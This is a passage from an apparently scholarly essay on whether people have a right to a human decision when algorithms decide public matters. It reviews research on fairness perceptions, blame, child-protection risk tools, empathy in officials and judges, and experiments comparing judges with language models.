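Aziz Huq concludes that the reasons offered for a general right to a human decision do not justify one. He also questions the contrast between human and machine decisions, because people design the software and choose how to use it. A demand for a human decision is therefore a demand about when a person gets involved. Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Statisticians call a forecast well calibrated if, for instance, events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time.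 Huq's proposed right is broader, and includes protections for due process, privacy and equality.

Two of his examples support opposite conclusions about human judgement. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using software that was very good at locating defective water pipes. The people who then chose where to dig found far fewer of them. In Arkansas, an automated background check flagged Catherine Taylor by mistake and she lost out on federal housing assistance. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Both cases are about accuracy, so neither tests the claim that a human decision has value in itself. Flint does show that respecting people's preference for human judgement can leave them worse off.

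Aziz Huq also makes an exception for decisions that involve ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements, which he thinks machines should not make. He nevertheless regards welfare decisions, and the predictive parts of bail and sentencing, as suitable for machines. Susienka could reply that every prison sentence involves a morally charged judgement. The two therefore disagree less about moral judgement than about how much of an official's work is prediction. In the housing case, both could let software decide whether the woman's income is low enough, but neither could easily let it decide whether a carer should have to wait six months.

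Public opinion may not favour human decisions for long. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Aziz Huq's article, suggests that people may eventually demand decisions by AI. Susienka cites a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some legislators with AI, and she takes this as a sign of how far people have stopped trusting one another. If the right to a human decision is based on dignity, a change in public opinion would not remove it, though more people might waive it.

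### Choices that nobody should have to carry

Susienka thinks something is lost when nobody bears the weight of a hard decision. But Danaher (2022) argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that it is sometimes better if nobody has to bear it.

Danaher's argument concerns tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and meeting one does not cancel the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may have good reasons to choose the younger, but she still has a duty to the older. Danaher draws on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. If you discover which of two conflicting beliefs is true, you drop the other. But if you want two incompatible holidays and choose one, you may go on wishing you had taken the other. Williams thought that moral conflicts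 leave regret or guilt in the same way. Public bodies face many such choices because they have limited money to divide between people with equally serious needs.

Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that nothing was lost, but this hides the truth. They can make the choice themselves and live with the consequences, but this can lead to excessive guilt and unfair blame. Or they can hand the choice to someone else, but this may only move the burden, as when Facebook's content moderators look at disturbing material to protect other users from it. Danaher assumes that present-day machines do not suffer in this way, so a society could reduce the burden on people by using machines to make some tragic choices.

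The benefit disappears if people blame whoever installed the machine for the outcome. Danaher therefore thinks society should sometimes accept a responsibility gap, where a machine causes harm and no one is responsible.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation can have this effect. He thinks hospital managers who let software divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher answers that the decision to delegate can be blameless even if every possible allocation would wrong someone. For example, two farmers who cannot agree on how to share a field may go to an arbitrator so that they don't have to settle it themselves. Danaher adds that it is often unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, whoever makes it.

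Organisations may also use software to conceal their own part in a harm, which some philosophers call "agency laundering". When journalists found that Facebook's advertising system had offered antisemitic categories, the company pointed to the system's complexity. Danaher acknowledges this risk. He wants open discussion before anyone hands a tragic choice to a machine, and suggests that social insurance could compensate people for unexpected harm.

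Danaher's argument applies to fewer cases than it might seem. Refusing housing support because a rule's drafters forgot about carers is a correctable mistake, not a tragic dilemma. Even in real dilemmas, he says more about the burden on the decision-maker than about the person who loses. If the doctor's duty to the older patient persists after she chooses the younger one, the older patient's family may have an especially strong claim to hear a person acknowledge it. Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall. She and Danaher could therefore agree that something is lost and still disagree about how much relieving the decision-maker is worth.

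### What affected people think

Lawmakers may hope that human oversight will at least make a process seem fair to the people it affects. The evidence is mixed. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge how a bank had treated Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application it had rejected. They varied whether the bank explained its decision and whether an employee checked cases where the software had low confidence. They also varied whether Kim could contest the decision, either by objecting and supplying more information to the same process or by asking a different person to decide again.

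The chance to contest the decision clearly made the procedure seem fairer. Oversight by an employee made no detectable difference, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. The two ways of contesting the decision did about equally well, although only one guaranteed that a person would look at the case. Further analysis, which the researchers had not planned, suggested that participants found the process more ethical when a new person decided, and that oversight of the first decision slightly lowered their ratings for consistency and lack of bias.

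People felt that Kim had little say, even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, average ratings of Kim's voice in the process rose from −1.84 without an appeal to −0.81 when Kim could object and −0.65 when a new person decided. In written comments, 75 of the 267 participants wanted more human involvement, while 39 thought software helped remove human prejudice.

These results fit the right to be heard better than the idea that a person's presence is valuable in itself. But Yurrita and colleagues tested a limited form of oversight. The employee stepped in only when the software was unsure, so participants could not tell whether anyone had looked at Kim's application. They were also reading about someone else's loan, and people who have just lost their own housing support might care more about who decided.

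A later experiment, described in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), was more favourable to human involvement. It was based on a system that the city of Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. After interviewing 21 people who let their homes to tourists, the researchers gave 223 others a scenario in which a municipality used either software alone or software together with a person. Participants rated the combination as more capable and more benevolent, and further analysis suggested that they also thought it had more integrity. Those who saw the decision-maker as capable and honest tended to think the process fairer, so a human reviewer may improve perceived fairness indirectly. Yurrita and colleagues do not report the same link for benevolence, the quality closest to empathy.

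They also describe earlier, inconclusive research. Wang and colleagues, for example, found no significant gain in perceived fairness even when a person supervised every decision. Perceived fairness is also a poor guide to what people are owed, because a reviewer with no power to change anything could make an unjust refusal easier to accept without making it more just.

### Who takes the blame

A reviewer who signs decisions also becomes someone to blame for them. A European Commission report on autonomous vehicles, which Danaher summarises, distinguishes several kinds of responsibility gap. After an accident, there may be nobody to explain what happened, nobody to blame and nobody to pay. Before an accident, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it and nobody inclined to take responsibility. An organisation can easily fill the gap in blame by putting a person's name on each decision,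 but this does not give that person any more power to prevent harm.

Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. Danaher cites her example of automated driving, where blame can fall on users who had no say in how the system was designed or run. In a 2019 report for the Council of Europe, which Susienka quotes, Karen Yeung warned that supervisors of automated systems could become scapegoats because they are reluctant to intervene and have only partial control.

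This could happen in a housing office. The official was the last person to handle the file, and her manager can show that she was allowed to override the software. An outsider would find it much harder to show that a designer chose a bad threshold or that the manager gave her too little time. The official then takes the blame for a judgement she never really made. Susienka asks for nearly the opposite, someone who takes responsibility before the decision and not merely after it goes wrong.

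*In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference paper on moral psychology, reports two experiments with 780 participants that suggest the public may add to the problem. Participants read about a hospital where an AI system called Astra wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. They rated the moral responsibility of Astra, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

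The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. In one version the system needed the nurse's authorisation, in another the nurse intervened only when necessary, and in a third the hospital had given up control once the system was running. Ratings for the nurse were very similar in the first two versions but differed from the third by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect. Ratings for the IT staff and the board also changed by more than 0.73 standard deviations when the nurse had no role. Ratings for Astra stayed the same. Participants evidently cared whether the nurse was involved at all, but not whether the nurse had to approve each decision or intervened only when necessary, a distinction that lawyers and scholars consider very important.

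The second experiment, with 520 people, combined these roles with two conditions that some philosophers think are necessary for meaningful human control. The system must respond reliably to the reasons that the relevant people would consider decisive, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and where it fails. Participants assigned more responsibility to the IT staff and the board in the half of the versions that did not meet these conditions. *In the loop, out of sync* calls these effects pronounced, although they accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings for the staff and 3 per cent for the board. Ratings of the nurse's responsibility did not change significantly.

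Blaming the nurse can be fair, since a nurse who approves an obviously wrong classification may have been careless. A story about a death in hospital may also provoke more blame than one about a refused benefit claim. But a badly designed system should normally partly excuse the person operating it, and these participants made no such allowance for the nurse.

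## What the reviewer can see of the case

It is fair to blame an official for approving a wrongful refusal only if she could have discovered that it was wrong. In the housing case, that depends on what her screen shows. Suppose it shows only a score of 17 out of 20 for the risk that the claimant is ineligible. That score could result from fraud, from an out-of-date payroll record or from a job given up to nurse a sick mother. She cannot tell which from the score alone, so empathy would not help her judge the case.

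If she also has the file the software used, she can compare the dates of the two income records and notice that one is old. She can also weigh a recorded fact differently, for instance by making allowances for a claimant who is only nineteen. But she can't find a fact that nobody recorded, such as the mother's illness. So a reviewer who sees only the inputs and the score will rarely find a moral reason that the software didn't take into account.

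The reviewer can also learn facts from outside the system, perhaps in a letter from the neighbour who lent the money, but only if someone thinks to send them. An official who talks with the claimant can ask why she left work and follow up on her answer, and so may learn things that neither of them knew would matter.

Some of the best field evidence on this subject comes from American child protection agencies. A teacher, doctor or neighbour reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, and staff decide whether to send an investigator. An investigation may protect the child, but it also intrudes on a family that may have done nothing wrong. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) point out that staff often make this decision without visiting or speaking to the family. The evidence therefore concerns files and outside facts, and does not show what a conversation with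 the affected person would add.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a 17-month trial in a large Colorado county. The trial began in November 2020 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five social workers, each team led by at least one supervisor, met on weekday mornings to go through the new reports. For each report, they read out the allegation, looked up the family's history, and talked until they all agreed on what to do. They sent an investigator in about 30 per cent of cases.

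The researchers randomly assigned each household to one of two groups. For one group, the team could consult a tool that scored every child from 1 to 20 and displayed the household's highest score most prominently. The score reflected the child's predicted chance of entering foster care within two years, which ranged from under 0.5 per cent at a score of 1 to 48 per cent at a score of 20. For the other group, the screen showed no score.

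The tool relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection services. It did not use the new allegation, because the text of incoming reports never reached the state's servers. Workers knew what kinds of data the tool used, but they got no explanation of individual scores and did not have to consult the tool. They recorded a score in at least 73 per cent of the cases where one was available.

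Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. Children whose teams could see a score had 21 per cent fewer admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.068), just above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

An index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the way they combined them. In an analysis they had not planned, they also found 60 per cent fewer children in the worst 1 per cent of the index (p = 0.004). Repeat reports and removals from home did not change significantly. All six kinds of visit became less common, so the trial is good evidence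 of a benefit, though its size is uncertain.

Grimon and Mills found that the teams did not achieve this by obeying the score. Teams that saw a score chose different families to investigate, but no more families overall and no more of the high-scoring ones. When the team had seen a score, investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent otherwise, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate came to somewhat less harm.

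The teams' discussion notes suggest how a score based on the past could improve decisions that did not follow it. When teams had the tool, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059). They were also 4.3 points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", which relate the current report to the family's history (p = 0.039). The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, such as those whose notes contained question marks or the word "unclear". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together old records and left them more attention for the current allegation.

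This explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers chose the groups of words themselves, and a statistical model given the notes was only slightly better than chance at telling whether a team had seen a score. Seeing any score at all may also have reminded workers to think about the family's history. The researchers studied what workers noticed and did not measure how much sympathy they felt.

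The findings on disparities are less certain. In the group without scores, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children suffered more harm than other children. The estimates suggest the tool reduced these gaps by 50 to 80 per cent, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to a problem with a software command.

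The tool also seems to have changed whom teams investigated. Without it, they investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, whereas with it the rates were similar. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children.

### What the tool would have done alone

People made the decisions in both groups of the trial, so the experiment shows only that the tool helped the workers. The case for human oversight also requires that the workers improved on the tool, and the evidence for that is weaker. The law did not allow an algorithm to decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if one had.

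They took the children whose teams had seen no score, ranked them by the score they would have had, and assumed that the tool would have selected the top 30 per cent for investigation. Where this matched what the team had done, they used the child's real outcome. Where the team had investigated but the tool would not have selected the child, they assumed, in the tool's favour, that the child would have been no worse off without an investigation.

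That left the children whom the team had not investigated but would have if it had followed the tool. Nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped them, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values for the benefit, *R*. They estimated each child's harm as max(*y* − *R*, *H*), where *y* is the harm the child actually suffered and *H* is the lowest possible level of harm. For example, if a child scored 0.8 on the harm index and the assumed benefit is 0.5, the estimate is 0.3.

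For any assumed benefit below one standard deviation, children did better on average when workers decided with the tool than when the tool decided alone, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. With larger assumed benefits, children did about equally well either way.

This is weaker than the randomised result because the tool never decided any child's case. The estimate depends on *R*, which Grimon and Mills had to assume was the same for every child. The tool was also easy to beat because it ignored the allegation. It would have given a low score to a child with no history whose teacher reported sexual abuse, although state law requires an investigation in such a case. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how workers would fare against software that used the contents of the report.

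Estimating which children the tool would have selected for investigation requires fewer assumptions than estimating what would have happened to them. On its own, the tool would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without it. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the extra investigations would have protected those children better, so the workers may have spared some families a pointless investigation.

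### Earlier evidence from Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a similar tool in August 2016. For about a year and a half, a fault caused it to miscalculate some scores, often because a database query wrongly returned zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether workers could tell when a score was wrong. They calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had been shown.

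When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers ordered an investigation in almost 60 per cent of the cases where the correct score was higher, but in only about 30 per cent of the others. Their suspicions were usually sound, since the agency offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases it investigated, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale, where the tool marked cases for mandatory investigation and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close one. They investigated 66 per cent of all marked cases, but only 57 per cent of those marked by mistake.

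De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to other information was a key reason. Workers still heard the call and could open the county's database, which showed a family's true history even when the tool had counted it as zero. The study measures how well people catch errors, because it treats the score the tool should have given as correct. It does not show that workers noticed moral reasons that a correct score would have left out.

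Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) come closer to that question in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. They compared the workers' decisions with an imaginary policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. Under that policy, 71 per cent of Black children and 51 per cent of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9 points.

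A smaller gap does not by itself show good judgement, because workers who ignored the score and decided at random would have narrowed it too. So it matters that Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 staff, who could give reasons for disagreeing with the tool. One caseworker wanted to close a case with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so investigating the home would achieve nothing. Another wanted to investigate despite a low score because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine and someone had made a similar report before.

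Several workers also thought the tool gave families who relied on public services scores that were too high. The county has no record of therapy that a family pays for privately, but a poorer family's treatment adds to its file. This objection to the data is moral as well as factual, and no one would have raised it from seeing the score alone. However, the researchers made these observations in 2021, several years after the decisions they had analysed, and the workers were by then using a newer version of the tool. Their reasons may therefore not explain the earlier numbers.

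The county then supplied corrected data, and the same team repeated its calculations. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report that the main result held, with a gap of 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for workers using it. But while the tool had looked more accurate than the workers in the original data (51.0 to 46.5 per cent), the workers looked more accurate in the corrected data (50.4 to 48.4 per cent). Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can show which is more accurate.

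The corrected figures also imply that the gap was 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool. On these data, the workers prevented the tool from widening the gap but hardly narrowed it compared with their earlier decisions.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) give the tool more credit in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. Two of the three helped develop the tool. They call the comparison with a tool acting alone "purely theoretical", because the county never meant to use it that way. Instead, they compared 79,725 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. The racial gap in investigations shrank by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11. The effect was strongest among the highest-risk reports, where the tool made investigation the default and a supervisor had to approve any exception.

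The two studies are compatible, since workers using the tool could produce a smaller gap than the workers or the tool would alone. But they support different views of human judgement. Cheng and colleagues credit workers with correcting the tool, while Rittenhouse and colleagues think the default limited the workers' own bias. The overall gap widened again over time, although the improvement among high-risk reports lasted.

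Other assessments are less enthusiastic. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) summarises a county-commissioned evaluation that found that part of an initial gain in accuracy faded and that outcomes showed no "large or consistent" differences between racial groups. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls it ironic that the tool has made decisions more complicated and left call screeners to reduce its biases.

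### What the two counties had in common

In both counties, the people making the decisions knew things the tool did not, and they discussed cases with each other. Colorado's teams had to agree. In Allegheny, a caseworker and a supervisor reviewed each report and often consulted colleagues in nearby cubicles. If one worker overlooked a detail, there was a fair chance that someone else would mention it.

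Workers could also depart from the score, though Allegheny made this harder for the highest scores. They knew roughly what the tool took into account, so they knew where to look for what it had missed. But some Allegheny workers believed that receiving public benefits raised a family's score, whereas the county says it was associated with a lower score for 45 per cent of families.

Neither county showed the score to the investigators who visited families. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says this prevents the score from affecting later decisions about whether maltreatment occurred or whether to remove a child. The person who meets the family can therefore form an opinion without first seeing the score.

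Nobody has tested these conditions separately, so it is unclear which matter most. In Colorado, larger teams seemed to reduce some disparities further, but the researchers did not assign team sizes at random. Many Allegheny workers had learned to read case records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether newer staff would do as well. Research on bail judges suggests that extra information can also mislead. Eiermann (2024) notes that most studies of how risk tools affect officials' decisions cover a single jurisdiction, so it is uncertain how far their findings apply elsewhere.

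A housing official who works alone, with only the file the software has already processed, has few of these advantages. More capable software can also reduce them. The Colorado workers had an advantage because the tool could not use the allegation. A language model could read it, and a worker with no other source of information would then have nothing to add to what the model was given. These field studies all concern statistical scores, so they cannot show how much a reviewer would still add to a language model's assessment.

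### Whether explanations can replace facts about the person

The EDPS recommends that automated systems explain each decision clearly, so that reviewers can judge whether the logic is sound. For a risk score, this usually means listing the inputs that affected it most. If the housing official learned that payroll income had produced the high score, she might check the date of the record and find the mistake. She might also notice that the list left out the claimant's reasons for leaving work, and decide to ask about them.

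But the list cannot include the mother's illness, because the software derives it from the same inputs as the score. The list might also discourage the reviewer from looking further. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this possibility about Allegheny, where the tool gave no explanations. Seeing the inputs behind each score might have helped workers notice that some were wrong. It might also have led them to trust the summary and stop checking the original records, and they would then have missed more children at risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand how the system worked but did not help them judge whether its output was correct.

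The Colorado workers did well without explanations of individual scores. They knew that the tool summarised a family's history and left out the new allegation, so they understood that assessing the allegation was still their job. A reviewer looking for moral reasons may find a plain statement of what the software leaves out more useful than a detailed account of how it weighs the rest.

A language model that had read the claimant's letter could include facts about her in its explanation, not just a list of inputs. The official would then depend on the model to pick out the facts that matter. If its summary left out the mother's illness, an official who read nothing else would have no reason to suspect an omission.

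## What empathy does to a reviewer's decision

Suppose the housing official does find out that the claimant left work to nurse her mother. The rule still makes anyone who gives up a job wait six months, so the official has to decide whether to look for an exception. Supporters of human oversight expect empathy to make the official look for one. But empathy may also make the official look harder for exceptions when claimants write touching letters.

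### The case for empathy in public offices

The law professor Cary Coglianese thinks an automated government could be faster, more consistent and less corrupt than the present one but still lack the empathy the public needs. In The Regulatory Review's *Empathy in an Automated State*, he suggests that software take over routine work so that officials can become "empathy workers" who listen to people facing life-altering decisions. He prefers a right to human empathy over a right to a human decision, because a right to a human decision could deprive the public of more accurate and less biased decisions, and many human decisions aren't empathic anyway.

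This proposal separates empathy from the decision. An empathy worker could listen to the woman for an hour, and software could then refuse her claim on the same grounds as before. She might feel better treated but would still be unable to pay her rent.

Ranchordás (2022), in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, wants empathy to change outcomes too. People make mistakes on tax returns and benefit forms, especially if they are ill, poor or unused to computers. Officials used to overlook some first-time errors, but an automated system may treat them as signs of fraud. Dutch tax authorities, relying on large databases and algorithms, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. Some investigations began with a simple administrative error, and many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The law gave officials little room to consider anyone's circumstances.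 The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Ranchordás wants authorities to ask first whether a service needs automating, and to keep an offline route open for people who can't use the digital one. After a decision, they should have a duty to forgive honest mistakes explained by severe illness, extreme poverty or similar hardship. An official might accept a late appeal, allow more time to find evidence or hold another hearing. The official might also require the authority to prove what its software has flagged, so that the claimant doesn't have to disprove it.

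Some legal systems already do a little of this. Since 2018, French law has recognised a right to make a first mistake when dealing with the authorities. In *Henderson v. Shinseki* (2011), the US Supreme Court sided with a mentally ill Korean War veteran who had missed a 120-day deadline by 15 days. Ranchordás treats the case as an example of considering the parties' positions. But the court said it ruled this way because Congress had set up the scheme to help veterans, a reason closer to Aristotle's equity than to sympathy for one man.

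Ranchordás limits the duty to forgive because unlimited leniency would make the law unpredictable and could encourage favouritism. She says she does not want individualised justice or regular exceptions, but she also wants officials to decide case by case whether someone's circumstances are exceptional, and these aims are hard to combine. A computer could apply the simplest version of her proposal, which is to forgive every first mistake. An official is useful for judging whether a mistake was honest or whether an illness really explains a missed deadline. The woman in the housing case made no mistake, so forgiveness would not help her. She needs an official who sees that the rule fits her situation badly.

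Adding a person to the process does not guarantee any of this. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, MiDAS, produced about 34,000 false accusations. Ranchordás reports an error rate of 93 per cent where nobody reviewed the accusation and 44 per cent where somebody did, so the reviewers still let through many false accusations. The difference between the two rates does not measure how much the reviewers helped, because they may have had easier cases.

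### From a cue to a changed decision

Empathy can affect a decision in several stages, though their order can vary. The official learns something about the claimant from a cue, such as a sentence in a letter or a tremor in the claimant's voice. She works out what the claimant's situation is like and may feel some of the same distress. She starts to care what happens and looks for a lawful way to help. In *Empathy as a Public Value*, Beck and Ranchordás (2024) describe a duty to recognise what people are going through and respond with suitable help, which does not require officials to share people's distress or feel sorry for them.

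This process may never start if the file leaves out the cue, and an official working from a screen doesn't see the claimant's face or hear their voice. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) cites an experiment in which people who watched a video of parts of a trial reacted more emotionally than people who read the transcript. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments also suggest that distance from a victim makes it easier to harm them. A long queue causes trouble later in the process. The official may understand the woman's situation and care about it, but every extra minute spent on this claim delays someone else's.

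A written file can still affect how officials feel about a person, because it may mention that person's illness, age or criminal record. Whoever designs the form therefore has some control over whom officials feel sorry for.

The claimant's manner matters too. Ranchordás describes a study by Jensen and Pedersen of street-level bureaucrats, the officials who deal with the public directly. Empathy affected how these officials used their discretion, but how much they showed often depended on the citizen's attitude towards them. This is worrying because a person about to lose her home may well be rude, and may receive less empathy as a result.

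### Whom empathy favours

The psychologist Paul Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight in his book *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he mainly means sharing another person's feelings. He argues that it favours people who are nearby, similar to us or easy to picture over everyone else. He also argues that it doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering, since nobody can feel the distress of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly. The philosopher Jesse Prinz made similar objections in 2011. He added that moral judgement doesn't require empathy, since a person can condemn tax evasion without imagining how any particular victim feels. Prinz thinks other emotions, such as anger and guilt, often motivate people more strongly.

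The psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995) ran an experiment that resembles a benefits queue. Participants heard about Sheri, a terminally ill girl waiting for help from a charity, and could move her ahead of other children who had a stronger claim. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her up, compared with nearly three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt. The participants had not been imagining the feelings of the children she overtook.

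Ranchordás shares some of this concern. She notes that officials may show empathy only towards people whose identity resembles their own. She also cites research by Glynn and Sen, who found that American judges with daughters voted in a more feminist way on gender issues than judges with only sons. Their votes were not necessarily worse, since having a daughter may have taught these judges something true about women's lives, but nobody's case should depend on whether the judge has a daughter.

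The evidence that people favour identifiable victims is weaker than it once looked. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) invited people who had just earned five dollars to give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. People who read both gave $1.43, perhaps because the statistics reduced their sympathy for Rokia. But when Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 results from similar studies, they found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

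A reviewer also differs from a donor because every claimant whose file she opens is identified. She cannot see the others who need the same money, including those whose claims the software decided without referring them to her. Bloom's objection therefore still applies to her work, but it rests more on experiments like Batson's than on research into charitable giving.

Bloom recommends that officials show compassion, by which he means caring about people without sharing their feelings. An official who shares the woman's panic may do whatever ends it soonest, whereas concern for carers would give the official a reason to ask what will happen to the next carer. The official can test herself by asking whether she would make the same exception for a rude man who had left work for the same reason.

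Shared feeling may still help by drawing attention to a rule that an official would otherwise apply without thinking. Wistrich and colleagues report that Justice William Brennan of the US Supreme Court credited his opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) to his empathy for welfare recipients who might wrongly lose their benefits. The ruling entitled recipients to a hearing before their benefits stopped, so it protected many people whose stories Brennan had never heard, including some he might have disliked.

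### Judges and sympathetic defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested whether professional judges respond to how sympathetic a defendant is. They gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one. They also varied a weak precedent, an earlier decision on the same point of law.

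The rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants, but the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

Wistrich and colleagues had found similar effects with larger groups. They asked judges in New York and Canada whether a man caught with marijuana could rely on a doctor's statement that he had obtained only after his arrest. Some judges read about an unemployed 19-year-old with occasional mild seizures who was on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend. The others read about a 55-year-old accountant and father of three who was dying of bone cancer. The legal question was the same, but 54 per cent of judges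 dismissed the charges against the younger man and 84 per cent dismissed them against the older one.

In another experiment, Minnesota judges had to decide whether a city could strip-search everyone entering its jail. 84 per cent ruled against the city when the person suing was a student arrested at a protest, compared with 50 per cent when he was an armed robber. When Wistrich and colleagues had the plaintiff sue on behalf of a class of arrestees, support for the student fell to 65 per cent, while support for the robber was almost unchanged at 51 per cent. The evidence for this change is only suggestive (p = 0.07), but it fits Bloom's account, since judges who had to think about other arrestees seem to have been less affected by the individual plaintiff.

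Other experiments found no such effect. When Wistrich and colleagues gave Ohio appellate judges an earlier version of the strip-search case, a nun did slightly worse than an armed robber, though the difference could easily have been chance. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy mattered. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes the null result more informative. An earlier version of the paper (Klerman and Spamann, 2019) also reported that, unexpectedly, judges were more likely to choose whichever law fully compensated the injured person. Perhaps the judges responded to the injury even though they ignored how likeable the parties were.

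*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021), the largest of these experiments, had 299 judges from seven countries decide an international criminal appeal, but it does not settle the matter. Precedent again had barely any effect, and the estimated effect of the defendant's irrelevant characteristics was larger. Together, the experiments show that sympathy can affect judges but does not always. Wistrich and colleagues acknowledge that they chose extreme contrasts between people and mostly difficult legal questions. A judge's feelings would probably matter less in an ordinary case with clear law.

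### Language models given the same case

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the war crimes experiment with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Unlike the federal judges, the model followed precedent and was not affected by sympathy. It behaved more like law students. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the case to 91 students at elite American law schools, who responded to the law but not to the defendant.

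Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. They describe these attempts in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that another language model drafted and they edited. In one attempt they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another they told it to consider sympathy. Even when it acknowledged the sympathetic facts, it treated them as legally irrelevant.

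Newer models are similarly rigid. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions in cases where law and justice conflicted. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law and disregarded the law when instructed to do justice, while people tended to balance the two. Instructing the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still much more rigid than people.

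This suggests that the models could recognise what justice required but weighed it against the rules only when told to, and then went too far. An official making an equitable exception has to consider justice and the rules together. On this evidence, people had an advantage over these three models, though newer, stronger models may do better.

The same consistency can also be a strength. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described an experiment where human judges and AI models chose which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

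### Whether the judges were right to be moved

Posner and Saran think the judges' behaviour may be a sign of wisdom. They suggest that good judges know when following precedent strictly would produce an unjust result. In his lecture, Posner asked whether the audience would want law students to be judges. Experienced judges are generally better at judging than law students, so if GPT-4o resembles the students, it probably lacks something that judges learn.

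The argument overlooks that judges may be better than students overall, because they understand evidence and procedure, and still have acquired some bad habits. We can't tell whether sympathy improved a decision without knowing what the judges were responding to.

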